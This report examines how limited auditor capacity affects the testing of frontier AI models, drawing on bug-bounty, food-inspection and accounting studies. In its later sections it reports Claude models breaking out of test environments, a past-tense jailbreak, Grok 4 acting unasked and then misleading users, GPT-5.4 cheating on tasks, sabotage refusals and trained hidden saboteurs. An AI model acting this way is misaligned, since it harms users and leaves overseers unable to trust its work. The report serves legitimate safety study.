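Money is also scarce. Chris Canal, who runs the testing company EquiStamp, told Axios that a harder hacking test would require buying details of unpublished software flaws, at $50,000 to $100,000 each. Buying a hundred would cost at least half the US centre's annual budget.

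METR's 2025 tests in the table total only about ten weeks, but they were not evenly spread. Two of the models, one from Anthropic and one from OpenAI, launched in the same month. As in the queue example, this bunching can matter more than the yearly total.

### How quickly new models arrive

Google DeepMind released four models in the seven weeks to 18 November 2026, according to *Google continues to accelerate its release cadence with Gemini 4 Neon* (Artificial Analysis, 2026). Testing each model for 20 business days would take one team 80 business days, but the period contains only 35, so Google alone would keep more than two such teams fully occupied. Some of the four may have needed less testing, because the EU code lets developers skip an outside evaluation if they have shown that a model is as safe as an earlier one.

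Rival developers also launch models close together. Anthropic published the system card for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 on 1 September 2026, and OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra two days later. METR tested Anthropic's model, while Apollo and the UK institute tested OpenAI's. A team testing both models would have had to split its time in August between them.

The US framework of June 2026 gives the government more time with some models. According to the Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026), national security officials draw up a secret test of hacking ability, and the director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides which models meet the threshold. The government then asks participating developers to provide those models up to 30 days before first releasing them to "trusted partners", such as companies that run critical infrastructure.

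Thirty days is slightly longer than the EU's 20 business days, but it is a maximum and the scheme is voluntary. The scheme also adds no testers, so if three developers each submit a model in the same month, the officials have 30 days to test all three.

One government's testing can also reduce the time another has for its own. In September 2026 the White House asked the leading developers to withhold new models from the UK institute until US agencies had finished reviewing them. The institute regained access after 17 days, but Cavanaugh and Camilleri point out that it has no legal power to demand models and depends on developers' goodwill. If the arrangement had lasted, a backlog of US reviews could have reduced the time British testers had with every American model. A slow review of B's model might then have delayed the US review of A's model and left the UK institute fewer days to test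 it.

### Which limits can connect two model lines?

Two model lines can affect each other through their auditors only if both draw on the same limited supply, such as the auditors' hours or budget. Many of the limits that testers complain about are not shared, because a developer sets them for its own model and they would apply even if no other model existed.

OpenAI chose to limit METR to seven days with GPT-4.5 and not to let the UK institute read GPT-5's chain of thought. Developers also control late changes. OpenAI said it had fixed a problem with GPT-5.5's safeguards before launch, but the UK institute couldn't properly test the final version, according to Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026). Lawrence Chan, a former METR researcher, told Axios that testing periods are short and access is limited because the work is voluntary and testers have to stay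 on developers' "good side".

Testers who share a capped connection compete with each other over one model. The nearest ecological equivalent is interference among predators. This competition reduces the failures they find in the model but doesn't link that model to any other developer's.

Developers' limits still affect how strongly two lines are connected. Suppose a team has ten testers and a thorough audit takes 60 tester-days (a tester-day is one person working for one day). The table shows how much work the team can do on A's model, with and without an identical request from B for the same dates.

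| Time before launch | Usage cap | Tester-days on A alone | Tester-days on A with B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 business days | None | 60 | 60 |
| 5 business days | None | 50 | 25 |
| 5 business days | Enough for two testers | 10 | 10 |

In 20 days, the team of ten testers has 200 tester-days, more than enough to complete both audits. In five days, it has only 50, so adding B halves the work on A. If each developer also caps usage so that only two testers can work on its model at a time, adding B doesn't reduce the work on A, because eight of the ten testers would otherwise be idle.

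Short deadlines can therefore create coupling, and tight usage caps can hide it. The capped arrangement is the worst of the three for finding flaws, even though the two lines don't affect each other under it. If developers lifted their caps but kept their deadlines, testers would do more work on both models, and time spent on one line would begin to reduce the time left for the other.

The published cases mostly suggest that the access developers give is a tighter limit than the auditors' time. Apollo had three days with Astra, only two of them with fast access and a visible chain of thought, and would probably have accepted more time. But a team with several clients might not be able to use a longer period fully. Charnock and colleagues had to assume that the number of testers stays the same when the testing period gets longer. Days of access are public much more often than hours of work,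 so the available record can't show which limit is tighter.

Each developer wants to keep its confidential information from rivals, and Charnock and colleagues mention the risk that people who review several companies will carry knowledge from one to another. A tester might therefore assign separate staff to each client. Testing line B would then still reduce the hours available for line A, but failures in B would not reduce them further, just as when an auditor reserves half the week for each line.

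A shortage of testers could leave a model with no outside evaluation, because under the EU code a developer doesn't need an independent evaluator if it cannot find one after reasonable efforts. If B has booked the only suitable team, A may be able to launch without any outside test and still comply.

Rivalry between developers can also look like coupling. If A launches earlier because B has just released a better model, A's testers have fewer days to work. But this effect comes from competition for customers and would happen even if the two companies used different testers.

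### Several model lines inside one company

AI developers do most of their testing themselves. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 reports that the company ran most of the evaluations in-house, though it also uses outside testers' findings in its launch decisions. The card runs to more than 200 pages and covers subjects from biological weapons to eating disorders.

Anthropic prepared similar cards for Claude Sonnet 5 and Claude Opus 5. Each is a separate line with its own strengths and needs its own testing. Fable and Mythos add less work than two separate models would because they are the same model with different safeguards. Tests of the underlying model apply to both, and only the safeguards need separate tests.

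OpenAI's corrections to the Astra card give a glimpse of how work on different models overlaps. On 22 September 2026, 19 days after Astra's launch, the company:

- corrected Astra's scores on a health test that it had set up wrongly
- published Astra's results on updated alignment tests, which check whether a model respects its instructions and limits
- added information about two further models, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna

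A week later OpenAI added a section on "dots", a new kind of always-on agent that runs on Astra. If the same people handled all of this, checking and correcting the Astra results left them less time for the newer products. But OpenAI may have enough staff to avoid this, and the card doesn't identify who did the work.

Testing one model could affect the testing of another more strongly when both belong to the same company. One manager can move the whole red team to whichever model launches next, whereas an outside tester may have promised each client a certain number of days. But the manager can also see both models' problems, and could weaken this effect by delaying a launch, hiring more people or reusing a test.

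Outside audits also take up the developer's own staff time. Employees have to set up secure access, answer questions and supervise visitors, and Charnock and colleagues warn that a company may not have enough people with the right experience. Even if more auditing firms opened, they could therefore all be waiting for the same few employees. A long outside audit of one model line might also delay the company's internal testing of another.

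*Third-Party Assessments* (2025), a report from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of leading developers, lists extra capacity "during periods of intensive testing" as one reason to hire outside testers. Testers hired for this reason resemble predators that arrive from elsewhere when prey become common. The outsiders can help only if they are free, and they may not be if every developer is busy at the same time.

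### Could private auditors end the shortage?

The number of auditors can grow, and Brundage and colleagues want it to grow quickly. They propose a profession of private auditors, both commercial and non-profit, so that the public doesn't have to rely on developers' own checks or on governments to supply all the expertise. Auditors would earn tiered accreditation, which a non-profit "auditor of auditors" could withdraw. Demand would come partly from insurers and from governments that require audits before they buy AI systems.

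To expand the supply of independent assessors, the Federation of American Scientists suggests that the US Defense Department appoint research centres such as MITRE and MIT's Lincoln Laboratory under the June order. These centres already have secure buildings, technical staff and government contracts, and their funding doesn't depend on the developers they would assess. But an extra step would take time, and the centres' staff already have other work. In Britain, Cavanaugh and Camilleri want the AI Security Institute to help private testing firms grow, with official certification for those that meet its requirements.

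The wider business of checking AI systems employs about 12,500 people in the UK, and the government thinks it could be worth nearly £20 billion a year by 2030 with the right support. But someone who checks a bank's loan software can't necessarily test whether a leading model will help someone make a biological weapon. The Frontier Model Forum wrote in 2025 that few outside organisations could do rigorous and secure assessments of the most advanced models.

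New firms also have to find staff. If a private auditor hires five testers from the UK institute by offering better pay, the total number of testers stays the same. Auditors could also hire from developers, but Brundage and colleagues want a waiting period for people who move between developers and auditors in either direction. This would protect independence but slow hiring.

Better audits will also take more hours. Brundage and colleagues define four levels of assurance. The lowest roughly matches the best current practice and relies heavily on what the company tells the auditor. They want the most advanced developers to reach the second level soon, which requires auditors to see more confidential information and review the whole company. The two highest levels aren't yet feasible. If the number of auditors doubles while each audit takes twice as long, clients will compete for auditors'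 time as much as before.

Private auditors could well ease the shortage over several years, especially if automated tools take over routine tests, but they are less likely to help when two models launch in the same week. Extra firms also need access to the models, and if they all have to share one capped connection for three days, most of their new staff will have to wait.

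## Where inspectors are shared, does work on one case reduce what is found in another?

In several other fields, work on one case appears to reduce what is found in another, though the effect is usually small and some clients are unaffected. The best evidence comes from accounting firms, where extra work for one client seems to leave more errors undetected at certain others. Studies of freelance hackers have reached different conclusions about whether new clients draw hackers away from old ones. Food inspectors cite fewer violations as the day goes on, but more after visiting a dirty kitchen. There is very little direct evidence for AI.

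### Freelancers who choose where to search

Many companies run "bug bounty" programmes, which pay outsiders who report security flaws in their software. These programmes often run through HackerOne, a platform where independent researchers choose which ones to work on. If the number of researchers stays the same, a new programme should draw some of them away from older ones, much as predators move to areas with more prey, and the older programmes should then receive fewer reports.

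In *Given Enough Eyeballs, All Bugs Are Shallow?*, Maillart, Zhao and colleagues (2016) studied 35 public programmes on HackerOne up to February 2016. Most received a burst of valid reports within weeks of opening. Discoveries then declined roughly as time to the power −0.4, so a typical programme received about 40% as many reports in its tenth week as in its first, and about 20% as many after a year. Not every programme fitted this pattern, and Twitter's, for instance, received reports at an almost constant rate.

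The decline doesn't prove that researchers were leaving for other programmes, because the easy flaws also run out. But researchers did have good reason to leave. As someone reports more flaws in one programme, the rewards add up, but the chance of finding another flaw falls faster. Maillart and colleagues estimate that the expected payoff at a researcher's tenth flaw is about a third of the payoff at the first if the researcher stays in one programme, but about one and a half times as much as at the first if the researcher moves among programmes.

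They then tested whether launches reduced the number of reports that existing programmes received. Their regression related each programme's monthly reports to the number of programmes that opened that month, controlling for the programme's age, its average bounty and the popularity of the company's website. In the two simplest versions, each launch was associated with 1.2 to 1.4 fewer reports a month at each existing programme.

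When the researchers let the effect vary with age, brand-new programmes lost the most after a launch, between 1.2 and 2.3 reports a month. The loss shrank with age and reached zero for programmes 16 to 22 months old. The researchers had expected older programmes to lose more, because they have few easy flaws left to keep people interested. One possible explanation is that the regression measured the loss as a number of reports rather than as a percentage, and older programmes have fewer reports to lose.

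When a programme loses researchers, fewer of its flaws are found, because each person tends to find a limited number and different people find different ones. The number of flaws found rose slightly faster than the number of researchers, so half as many researchers would find a little less than half as many flaws. Maillart and colleagues still wanted researchers to move between programmes more, because a newcomer may see what everyone else has missed. Researchers can therefore find more flaws across the platform as a whole even while they find fewer in an older programme.

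### Did the launches cause the drop?

Sridhar and Ng (2021), in *Hacking for good*, objected that companies might join HackerOne because existing programmes were receiving a lot of reports. Launches would then cluster in months when reports were plentiful, which would tend to hide displacement. Other biases could exaggerate it. For example, if companies joined just after a boom, reports to existing programmes would have fallen anyway.

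To get round the problem, they used an instrumental variable, which is something that affects the number of launches but should affect reports only through launches. They chose the number of data breaches made public in the United States over the previous nine months, because a run of breaches may frighten executives into launching programmes. The method then uses only the variation in launches that breaches predict. The data covered more than 3,800 programme-months between August 2014 and January 2020 and included private programmes, which only invited researchers can join.

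The table compares the two studies. The intervals follow from the published standard errors.

| Study and method | Change in an existing programme's monthly reports per launch | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Maillart and colleagues, simplest regression | −1.24 | −1.83 to −0.64 |
| Maillart and colleagues, allowing for the new programmes' bounties | −1.35 | −1.99 to −0.71 |
| Sridhar and Ng, ordinary regression | −0.038 | Entirely below zero |
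| Sridhar and Ng, with the breach instrument | −0.067 | −0.22 to +0.09 |
| Sridhar and Ng, with the instrument, comparing each programme only with itself | −0.148 | −0.46 to +0.17 |

Sridhar and Ng concluded that they had no evidence that new programmes reduce the reports that others receive. But their instrumented estimates are larger than the ordinary estimate, and are not statistically significant only because they are much less precise. The breach count is the same for every programme in a given month, so it takes at most 66 different values across thousands of observations.

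The last interval includes a sizeable effect. The median programme received four valid reports a month. At −0.46 per launch, five launches in a month would reduce each existing programme's reports by 2.3, more than half the median, while at +0.17 they would add almost one. All eleven estimates in the paper, including the robustness checks, are negative, but they come from the same data and so aren't separate pieces of evidence.

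The instrument may also be flawed because news of breaches could prompt researchers to search harder, which would raise reports everywhere and mask any displacement.

These estimates could also miss slower displacement, because they measure the effect of the current month's launches rather than of the total number of programmes competing for researchers. A regression that compares each programme only with itself can't easily separate the effect of the programme's age from that of crowding on the platform, because both increase over time. Sridhar and Ng found that programmes at the 75th percentile of age received 2.56 fewer reports a month than those at the 25th. They attributed the gap to flaws becoming harder to find, but competition could explain some of it.

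The estimates of Maillart and colleagues may be so much larger because they studied only public programmes, which on average engage 3.5 times as many researchers as private ones. A new public programme probably attracts more researchers than a new private one, and private programmes may keep more of their researchers when a new programme opens.

Ng worked at HackerOne, which supplied the data and has a commercial interest in showing that new clients don't harm old ones. The two authors still warned that HackerOne and its rivals could exhaust the pool of researchers if they grew large enough, and that new programmes might then have a much clearer effect on existing ones. HackerOne's chief executive said the company was trying to prevent this by training newcomers and matching researchers to programmes that suited their skills.

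### Does better pay bring more searchers?

If higher rewards attract extra researchers, a programme that has lost some can replace them by paying more. Wang, Banchio and colleagues (2025), in *Incentives and Outcomes in Bug Bounties*, studied what happened when Google raised the rewards in its main programme in July 2024. The maximum reward for flaws in the most important systems rose from $31,337 to $101,010.

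Over the next six months, Google received 12.9 more confirmed flaws a month than before (95% interval 3.9 to 22.0), an increase of roughly a third. That is a weak response for the money. By their estimate, doubling the average payment would raise the number of flaws by about 20%, similar to the 10% to 20% that Sridhar and Ng estimated for HackerOne. The number of confirmed flaws in the most important systems rose proportionally far more, from one every three months to more than three a month.

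The number of newcomers hardly changed, but a few were unusually productive. Existing researchers found fewer flaws overall but more of the valuable ones, so part of the improvement came from them shifting effort within the programme.

Wang and colleagues could not tell where the productive newcomers to Google's programme came from. If they were new to bounty work, the total amount of searching grew, but if they had left another company's programme, Google gained searching that the other company lost. In ecological terms, it is unclear whether there were more predators or the same ones had gathered in a richer place.

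They also examined two Google programmes whose posted rewards had stayed the same. Researchers reported 16.5 flaws a month to these programmes after the change, compared with 14.9 before it, so there is no sign that researchers left them. However, the average payment in those programmes still rose by 76%, which weakens the comparison.

One episode does suggest that a company's own programmes can compete for the same few experts. In December 2024 Google offered a large grant to a small group of top researchers, and Wang and colleagues report that it drew their attention away from the regular programme. When Wang and colleagues excluded flaws in Google's cloud products, which had received a separate bounty programme in October, the overall increase in flaws disappeared, and they name the grant as one possible reason.

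Bounty researchers are more like freelance AI testers than like the staff of METR or the UK AI Security Institute. Google paid 632 bounty researchers in 68 countries in 2023, and a company can't stop them from switching to another company's program. An AI auditing team is much smaller, so losing one or two people to another model matters more. But its manager can reserve days for each client. If the team keeps to that plan, work for one client should be less likely to displace work for another than on an open platform.

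### Food inspectors on a long day

Food inspectors are employees whose pay doesn't depend on which restaurant has the most violations. In *Assessing the Quality of Quality Assessment*, Ibanez and Toffel (2017) analysed thousands of inspections of restaurants and other food businesses to see whether one visit affects how many violations an inspector cites at the next.

Ibanez and Toffel found effects in both directions. Each further inspection in a day yielded 3.15% fewer violations, or about 9% fewer by the fourth visit, which they attributed to fatigue. Inspections that threatened to keep the inspector at work late yielded 5.07% fewer. But each additional violation at one business raised the number that the inspector cited at the next by 1.51%. They argue that inspectors who have just seen poor hygiene expect more of it and so become stricter.

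Inspectors therefore cited fewer violations after an earlier case, but failures in that case raised the number they cited. Two extra violations at the previous stop would roughly offset the drop in citations from one extra visit. In the disc equation, failures in B's line can only take time away from testing A's. The equation omits the possibility that finding a failure makes an inspector more alert.

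A further analysis by Ibanez and Toffel indicated that the decline in citations during the day did not come from inspectors leaving the cleaner businesses until last. A rise in citations is harder to interpret, because an inspector who has just left a filthy kitchen may notice more at the next one or may be less forgiving of borderline faults.

Ibanez and Toffel think that inspectors miss real violations. The later published version of their paper, *How Scheduling Can Bias Quality Assessment*, estimates that inspectors would detect 11% more violations if health departments eliminated the losses from the daily schedule and doubled the carry-over from bad inspections. The effects of sharing a day can't apply to every visit, because about a third of the 5,328 inspector-days listed in *Online Supplement to How Scheduling Can Bias Quality Assessment* contained only one inspection.

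AI testers seldom finish several audits in a day, so the 3.15% figure doesn't apply directly to them. But they may read hundreds of answers from two models in one afternoon, and their attention could decline in the same way. Even when the tests are automated, the people who confirm the findings get tired. Testers might also look harder at A's model after an alarming discovery in B's, which would make up for some of the time they lost confirming it.

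### Accountants with one demanding client

An accounting firm's office is a closer match. Its staff audit many companies at once, each audit takes a long time, and deadlines are strict. Researchers can also learn about some of the errors auditors missed, because a company that discovers a material error in old accounts publishes a correction, called a restatement.

In *Distracted Auditors*, Hadjigavriel, Hansen and Vazquez studied lawsuits unrelated to a client's accounts, because these create extra work at that client without changing anything at the others. The auditor is not a defendant, but still has to examine documents, talk to the client's lawyers and check that the company has properly disclosed its possible losses. The researchers removed the sued companies from the data and followed other American clients of the same audit offices between 2000 and 2019.

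They expected busy auditors to neglect clients in other cities first, because visiting them takes more time. In years when an office had a sued client, its out-of-town clients became more likely to have accounts that later needed restating, by 2.2 percentage points relative to clients in the auditor's own city. This estimate comes from 23,212 company-years. Across all company-years in the data, 25.8% involved a restatement. In years without a lawsuit, the two groups did not differ significantly.

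The restatement rate for out-of-town clients was 1.6 to 1.9 percentage points higher in lawsuit years than in other years. For clients in the same city, it was 2.4 to 2.8 points lower, although that drop is statistically uncertain. If these estimates are right, the rate across both groups rose by less than one point. The lawsuit may mostly have led auditors to spend less time on distant clients and slightly more on nearby ones.

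Several other findings fit this explanation:

- Sued clients paid higher fees, which suggests that auditors did spend more time on them.
- Offices with a sued client were less likely to take on new clients.
- Out-of-town clients announced fewer restatements than local ones during the lawsuit year, but later had to correct more of that year's accounts.
- Takeovers and stock-market flotations, which also create extra work, had similar effects to lawsuits.

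Because the corrections came well after the errors, anyone who counted only the problems found during the lawsuit year might have thought that distant clients were doing well. Someone could make the same mistake about an AI model line whose auditors are busy elsewhere.

Large offices apparently absorbed the extra work. Hadjigavriel and colleagues split the offices by total fees and found a significant effect in the bottom three quarters but not in the top quarter. AI auditing teams are probably more like the smaller offices. But restatements reveal only errors that somebody eventually found, so the study could understate what distracted auditors missed. The study is also a working paper, and its result depends on the assumption that distance makes a client easier to neglect.

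That assumption may also apply to AI audits. Travel may not matter much, but a developer can be inconvenient to audit in other ways, such as by providing a slow connection or requiring auditors to work on its premises. If one client's model suddenly needed extra attention, a busy team might cut back first on the model that was most awkward to test.

Other studies of distracted accountants found similar results but are less convincing. *Distracted auditors, audit effort, and earnings quality* (Afzali, Afzali and Ittonen, 2024) treated financially distressed clients as the distraction, because their managers have stronger reasons to disguise poor results. Across 42,470 American company-years, when distressed companies supplied more of an audit office's fees, the office's healthy clients waited longer for their audit reports, paid lower fees and reported earnings that looked more inflated.

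The delays were small. Distracted offices took 3.3% longer, or about two days on a typical 60-day wait, but only 0.7% longer after the researchers made the comparison groups more alike. Delays were shorter at offices that specialised in the client's industry or whose firm had audited the client for longer. AI testers who already know a model line might likewise cope better with an interruption.

However, the results did not hold up when Afzali and colleagues compared each office, or each client, only with itself over time. Offices with many distressed clients may be slower or less careful than others, even in years when those clients cause no extra work. The lower fees are also puzzling, since a shortage of auditors' time would normally raise fees. Afzali and colleagues suggest that distracted offices have less bargaining power because they fear losing clients.

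In *Auditor distraction and audit quality*, Chang, Li and Luo (2022) treated bad news in some clients' industries as a distraction for their auditors. When this happened, the auditors' other clients became more likely to meet or beat analysts' profit forecasts, in a sample of 31,256 company-years. The auditors may have become less sceptical, but beating a forecast doesn't prove that a company's accounts are misleading.

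The extra work can also be something other than an audit. *The distraction effect of non-audit services on audit quality* (2021) reports more restatements at offices that put more emphasis on services other than auditing, even among clients that bought very few of those services. Several AI testing bodies also do research, build software or advise governments, so a model line competes with that work, as well as with other model lines, for their time.

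Time pressure could explain these results. Hadjigavriel and colleagues cite experiments in which accountants with less time ran fewer tests, and a 1978 survey in which more than half of auditors admitted that time pressure had made them compromise on quality. An AI tester short of time could likewise skip the slowest experiments or stop at the first plausible explanation of a strange result. The main difference is that an accountant normally has to finish the audit and sign a report, while an AI tester can decline to give an opinion, as Apollo did with Claude Opus 4.6.

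### When everyone's reports go to one desk

People who search for flaws independently can still depend on the same people to check what they find. Their reports then compete for the checkers' time, even if no searcher has moved from one company's software to another's. Many of the reports are invalid. Sridhar and Ng note that public bounty programmes receive about ten times as many invalid reports as private ones, and most reports Google receives do not lead to a confirmed flaw.

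The US National Vulnerability Database is a much larger example of shared inspection. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) runs it as a public catalogue of security flaws in products from many companies. Each flaw has an identifier called a CVE. More than 100,000 CVEs had been disclosed in 2026 by 18 November, according to Abdullahi (2026), in *2026 CVEs Pass 100,000*. That is more than 300 a day. If each one took only 15 minutes to check, the work would take about ten people working eight hours every day, including weekends.

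AI can add false reports faster than people can reject them. *AI slop is flooding the CVE pipeline with fake flaws* (Constantin, 2026) describes 55 entries from a single repository on GitHub, a code-sharing site. JFrog, a software security company, found that AI had invented 54 of them, yet they had still reached the government's database. One had received the highest possible severity score. A fake report can waste a checker's time or slip through because nobody checked it properly, and at least some of these clearly slipped through.

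In August, NIST asked for public advice on modernising the database for AI-powered vulnerability research, as Poireault (2026) reported in *NIST Seeks Public Input on AI-Ready NVD Modernization*. Leiserson, Lord and Zabierek responded in *The National Vulnerability Database in an Age of AI* with four proposals for rebuilding the system around it.

A heavy load and a batch of fakes do not prove that reports about one company's products delayed work on another's. Proving it would require knowing how long each company's reports waited before and after the surge. Still, the arrangement is very similar to that of an AI team that runs automated tests on two models and gives all the suspicious results to the same few people.

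Computers may also be able to do more of the checking. If they can reliably reject most false alarms, even a large number of reports need not take much time from the people who examine the rest. But as the fake CVEs show, rejecting reports quickly is useful only if the checks are good enough.

### What is known about AI auditors

No published study appears to have measured whether testing one developer's model reduces the number of failures the same team finds in another's. The closest documented case is from 2026, when the UK AI Security Institute paused its highest-risk cyber evaluations and a problem in one test delayed others.

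But the pause was a safety measure, and the institute might have stopped those tests even with plenty of spare staff. The delay also doesn't show how many failures testers missed, or in whose models, because they may have caught up before launch, used other tests or found the same problems later.

The White House's request that developers withhold new models from the British institute also delayed testing. But that delay came from a political decision about access, and would have happened even if the institute's testers had no other work.

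Testers' complaints about short deadlines are also not evidence that work on another model took time away from the audit, because developers set many of the limits.

Testers might have good reasons not to mention displacement. Telling A that its audit was shorter because of B could damage the relationship with A and reveal B's confidential launch plans. Testers also might not know what was displaced. If a team works on both models throughout the week, nobody may be able to say which extra experiment it would have run on A's model, or whether that experiment would have found anything.

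## When does auditing one model line help to find failures in another?

Testing B's models takes hours away from testing A's, but it can also help auditors find A's failures. They may learn what to look for, build a test that works on both lines, or discover something alarming enough to bring in money for more auditors. Knowledge and tests clearly carry over, though nobody has measured whether the gain outweighs the lost hours. Only the third route, adding auditors, works the way Holt described, and there is little sign of it so far.

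### Knowing what to look for

A good example began with the Hugging Face break-in, which OpenAI disclosed on 21 July 2026. Anthropic then found the three break-ins by Claude models while reviewing its own tests, according to its *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026). Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026) names the models as Opus 4.7, Mythos 5 and a research model that Anthropic did not plan to release.

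The three incidents involved six of 141,006 test runs (quoted in Willison, 2026), or about one in 23,500. The earliest dated from April and had apparently gone unnoticed for about three months, until OpenAI's disclosure gave Anthropic a reason to look. CyberScoop reports that Anthropic checked for signs that Claude had reached the internet from environments that should have been closed. That is much easier than searching 141,006 records for anything odd.

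The knowledge passed between the two companies through a public announcement, so they didn't need to share auditors. Shared auditors could pass on such a lesson sooner, but only if their contracts allowed it. Anthropic encouraged other developers to do similar reviews. By November, *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues, 2026) could cite reports of break-ins by Google's and Meta's models as well. It is unclear whether the earlier disclosures led to those discoveries.

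Auditors can also turn one model's failure into a test for other models. Anthropic built a simulation of the situation in which Mythos 5 had misbehaved and ran two newer models, Claude Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1, through it. Both took harmful actions much less often than Mythos 5, but still at rates that Anthropic found concerning. They took these actions only after stating that the environment was simulated, so they might behave differently in a real one.

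In a more deliberate exchange in the summer of 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic each ran their own safety tests on the other's public models, after both had relaxed some safeguards that would have interfered with the tests. OpenAI (2025) tested Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 and compared them with four of its own models.

In one test, OpenAI disguised each of 60 forbidden requests in about 20 ways. Putting a request in the past tense worked on both Anthropic's and OpenAI's models. For example, both Claude models answered a question about which tactics for promoting racism had been most effective in the past. The past tense worked even more consistently on OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-4.1, while its o3 model was more resistant. An auditor who found this weakness in one company's models would have had good reason to test for it in the other's.

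Another test carried over less well from OpenAI's models to Claude. Human testers had found conversations that led particular OpenAI models to break their instructions, and OpenAI replayed those conversations on Claude models. The Claude models did better than o3. OpenAI had expected this because the attacks were aimed at its own models. A replay can show whether a second model shares the first one's weakness, but it may miss weaknesses that only the second model has.

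Anthropic's tests also covered subjects OpenAI had not made a priority, such as whistleblowing and "bizarre behaviour", but most of the weaknesses they found were in areas OpenAI was already working on. Each company used its own team, so the exercise can't show whether one team would find more by auditing both model lines.

How often failures carry over probably depends on the kind of failure. Anthropic describes a study that tested models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI on more than 300,000 scenarios in which two principles conflicted. In many scenarios, the models responded very differently, even when they came from the same company. Models also differed in the sabotage tests that Souly and colleagues developed at UK AISI, a British institute. The institute found no sabotage by any model, but Claude Sonnet 4.5 and a preview version of Opus 4.5 often refused to do certain safety research.

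### Does the knowledge make up for the lost hours?

The net effect on A's line is the number of extra failures that auditors find because of what they learned from B, minus the number they miss because of the hours they spent on B:

change in A's weekly finds = sN(1 − c/t) − L

The symbols have these meanings:

- N is the number of failures that auditors find in B's line each week
- s is the share of those failures that A's line also has
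- t is the time it normally takes to find, confirm and report one failure in A's line
- c is the time it takes when the auditor already knows the failure from B's line
- L is the number of finds in A's line that the auditors lose each week by working on B

The term c/t is there because following up a hint uses time that the auditor could have spent on ordinary testing of A.

In the earlier invented example, an auditor who tests only A finds 0.89 failures a week, spending 45 hours on each. Suppose B's line also has 20 failures, and a failure the auditor already knows from B takes only five hours to confirm in A. The table shows how many failures the auditor finds in A's line each week.

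| Arrangement | No failures carry over | Half carry over | All carry over |
|---|---|---|---|
| One auditor, half the week for each line | 0.44 | 0.64 | 0.84 |
| The same, but B's failures are five times easier to find | 0.44 | 0.80 | 1.16 |
| B pays for a second full-time auditor | 0.89 | 1.28 | 1.68 |

These figures apply to the first few weeks, before many hints repeat what the auditor has already found in A. They also leave out time spent on hints that don't lead to a failure.

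In the first arrangement, auditing B reduces the number of failures found in A, even if the two lines have exactly the same failures. When failures are equally hard to find in both, searching A is the quickest way to find A's. Auditing B can help A if B's failures are easier to find, perhaps because auditors have better access to B. In the second arrangement, auditing B leaves the number of failures found in A unchanged when about 63% of B's failures carry over. If B comes with its own auditor, A loses no auditing hours and gains from every shared failure.

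Auditors already use easier models in this way. Anthropic's *Petri 2.0* (2026) recommends trying new test scenarios on several models, sometimes including older ones such as Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which misbehave more readily. If the older model misbehaves in a scenario, auditors can then try that scenario on harder targets. A scenario in which no model ever misbehaves may just be badly written.

### Tests that auditors can use again

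Petri is an open-source tool that Anthropic released in October 2025. One AI model, the auditor, holds simulated conversations with the model under test, and another scores the transcripts for behaviour such as deception. Researchers only have to describe a scenario to start it, and Anthropic says they can test an idea about a model's behaviour with "only minutes of hands-on effort".

The second version has 181 ready-made scenarios, 70 of them new. Anthropic ran all of them on every model in its comparison, once with each of two auditor models. Three judge models then scored each of the 362 transcripts per model. The same scenarios brought out different failures in different lines. Grok 4 often took actions that nobody had asked for and then misled users about them, while OpenAI's models rarely took surprising actions on their own. Adding another model line to such a comparison takes computing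 power but very little new design work.

Several organisations already share these tools. Petri runs on Inspect, a testing framework from the UK institute, and Anthropic used Petri in its collaboration with OpenAI, according to The Decoder. Anthropic reports that the UK institute made Petri a major part of its sabotage tests. Anthropic has since handed the tool's development to Meridian Labs, a non-profit, so that people will see its results as neutral.

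Suppose a test takes 200 hours to build and ten hours to run. Two teams that each build their own test and run it on one line would need 420 hours in total, while one team testing both lines would need 220. If each failure takes 45 hours to find, the 200 hours saved would be enough to find about four more. But two separate teams could save the same hours if one published its test, as Anthropic did with Petri, so the saving doesn't depend on sharing auditors.

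Running an old test again also takes work. METR uses one set of tasks to compare many models, and it tested models again when it enlarged the set and moved to Inspect, according to OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026). People still have to check the results. Based on all of GPT-5.4's successes, the first estimate was that it could manage tasks that take a person about 13 hours. Human reviewers found that it had cheated on some of them, and excluding those lowered the estimate to about six hours.

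The computing can be expensive too. In the UK institute's hacking tests, a tenfold increase in the amount of text that models could process improved their results by up to 59%, and the results were still improving at the highest limit. A rerun that sets a lower limit to save money could therefore miss an ability that a higher limit would reveal.

### What automated auditors find

Petri's scenarios still come largely from people, but a more ambitious kind of automated auditor decides for itself what to investigate. Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) tested how well this works in *AuditBench*. They trained 56 models to have hidden behaviours, such as flattery or a secret loyalty to a country, and not to confess them. An AI agent then investigated each model 16 times by questioning it, and ended each investigation with ten guesses about what was wrong.

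With ordinary chat alone, the agent included the right answer among its ten guesses in 35.5% of runs. The most useful added tool, in which another AI wrote many different passages for the model to continue, raised the rate to 58%. Some tools that helped with easier targets made the agent do worse on harder ones. Even in a successful run, most of the ten guesses could be wrong, and in a real audit somebody would have to check them.

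Repeated attempts help auditors find failures. VentureBeat reports that an automated investigator from 2025 found the root cause of a model's misbehaviour in 10% to 13% of attempts, but in 42% when another AI system combined the findings of several investigations. Some misses are therefore due to chance, and more computing power can overcome them.

Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues tested an automated auditor on a task closer to real pre-release work in *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur* (2026). They trained three models to sabotage Anthropic's work and mixed them with two harmless ones. Petri generated about 2,100 test conversations. The automated audit alone identified only one of the three saboteurs. A human researcher who also read some of the highest-scoring conversations correctly identified all five models within two hours.

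The automated auditor's summaries of individual conversations with the other two saboteurs almost always described the sabotage, but the system lost this evidence when it combined thousands of summaries into one report. The two harmless models also triggered false alarms because they misbehaved more than Anthropic's released models do. For example, one gave a misleading report when it was supposed to be monitoring another system. In a real audit, people would have had to follow this up.

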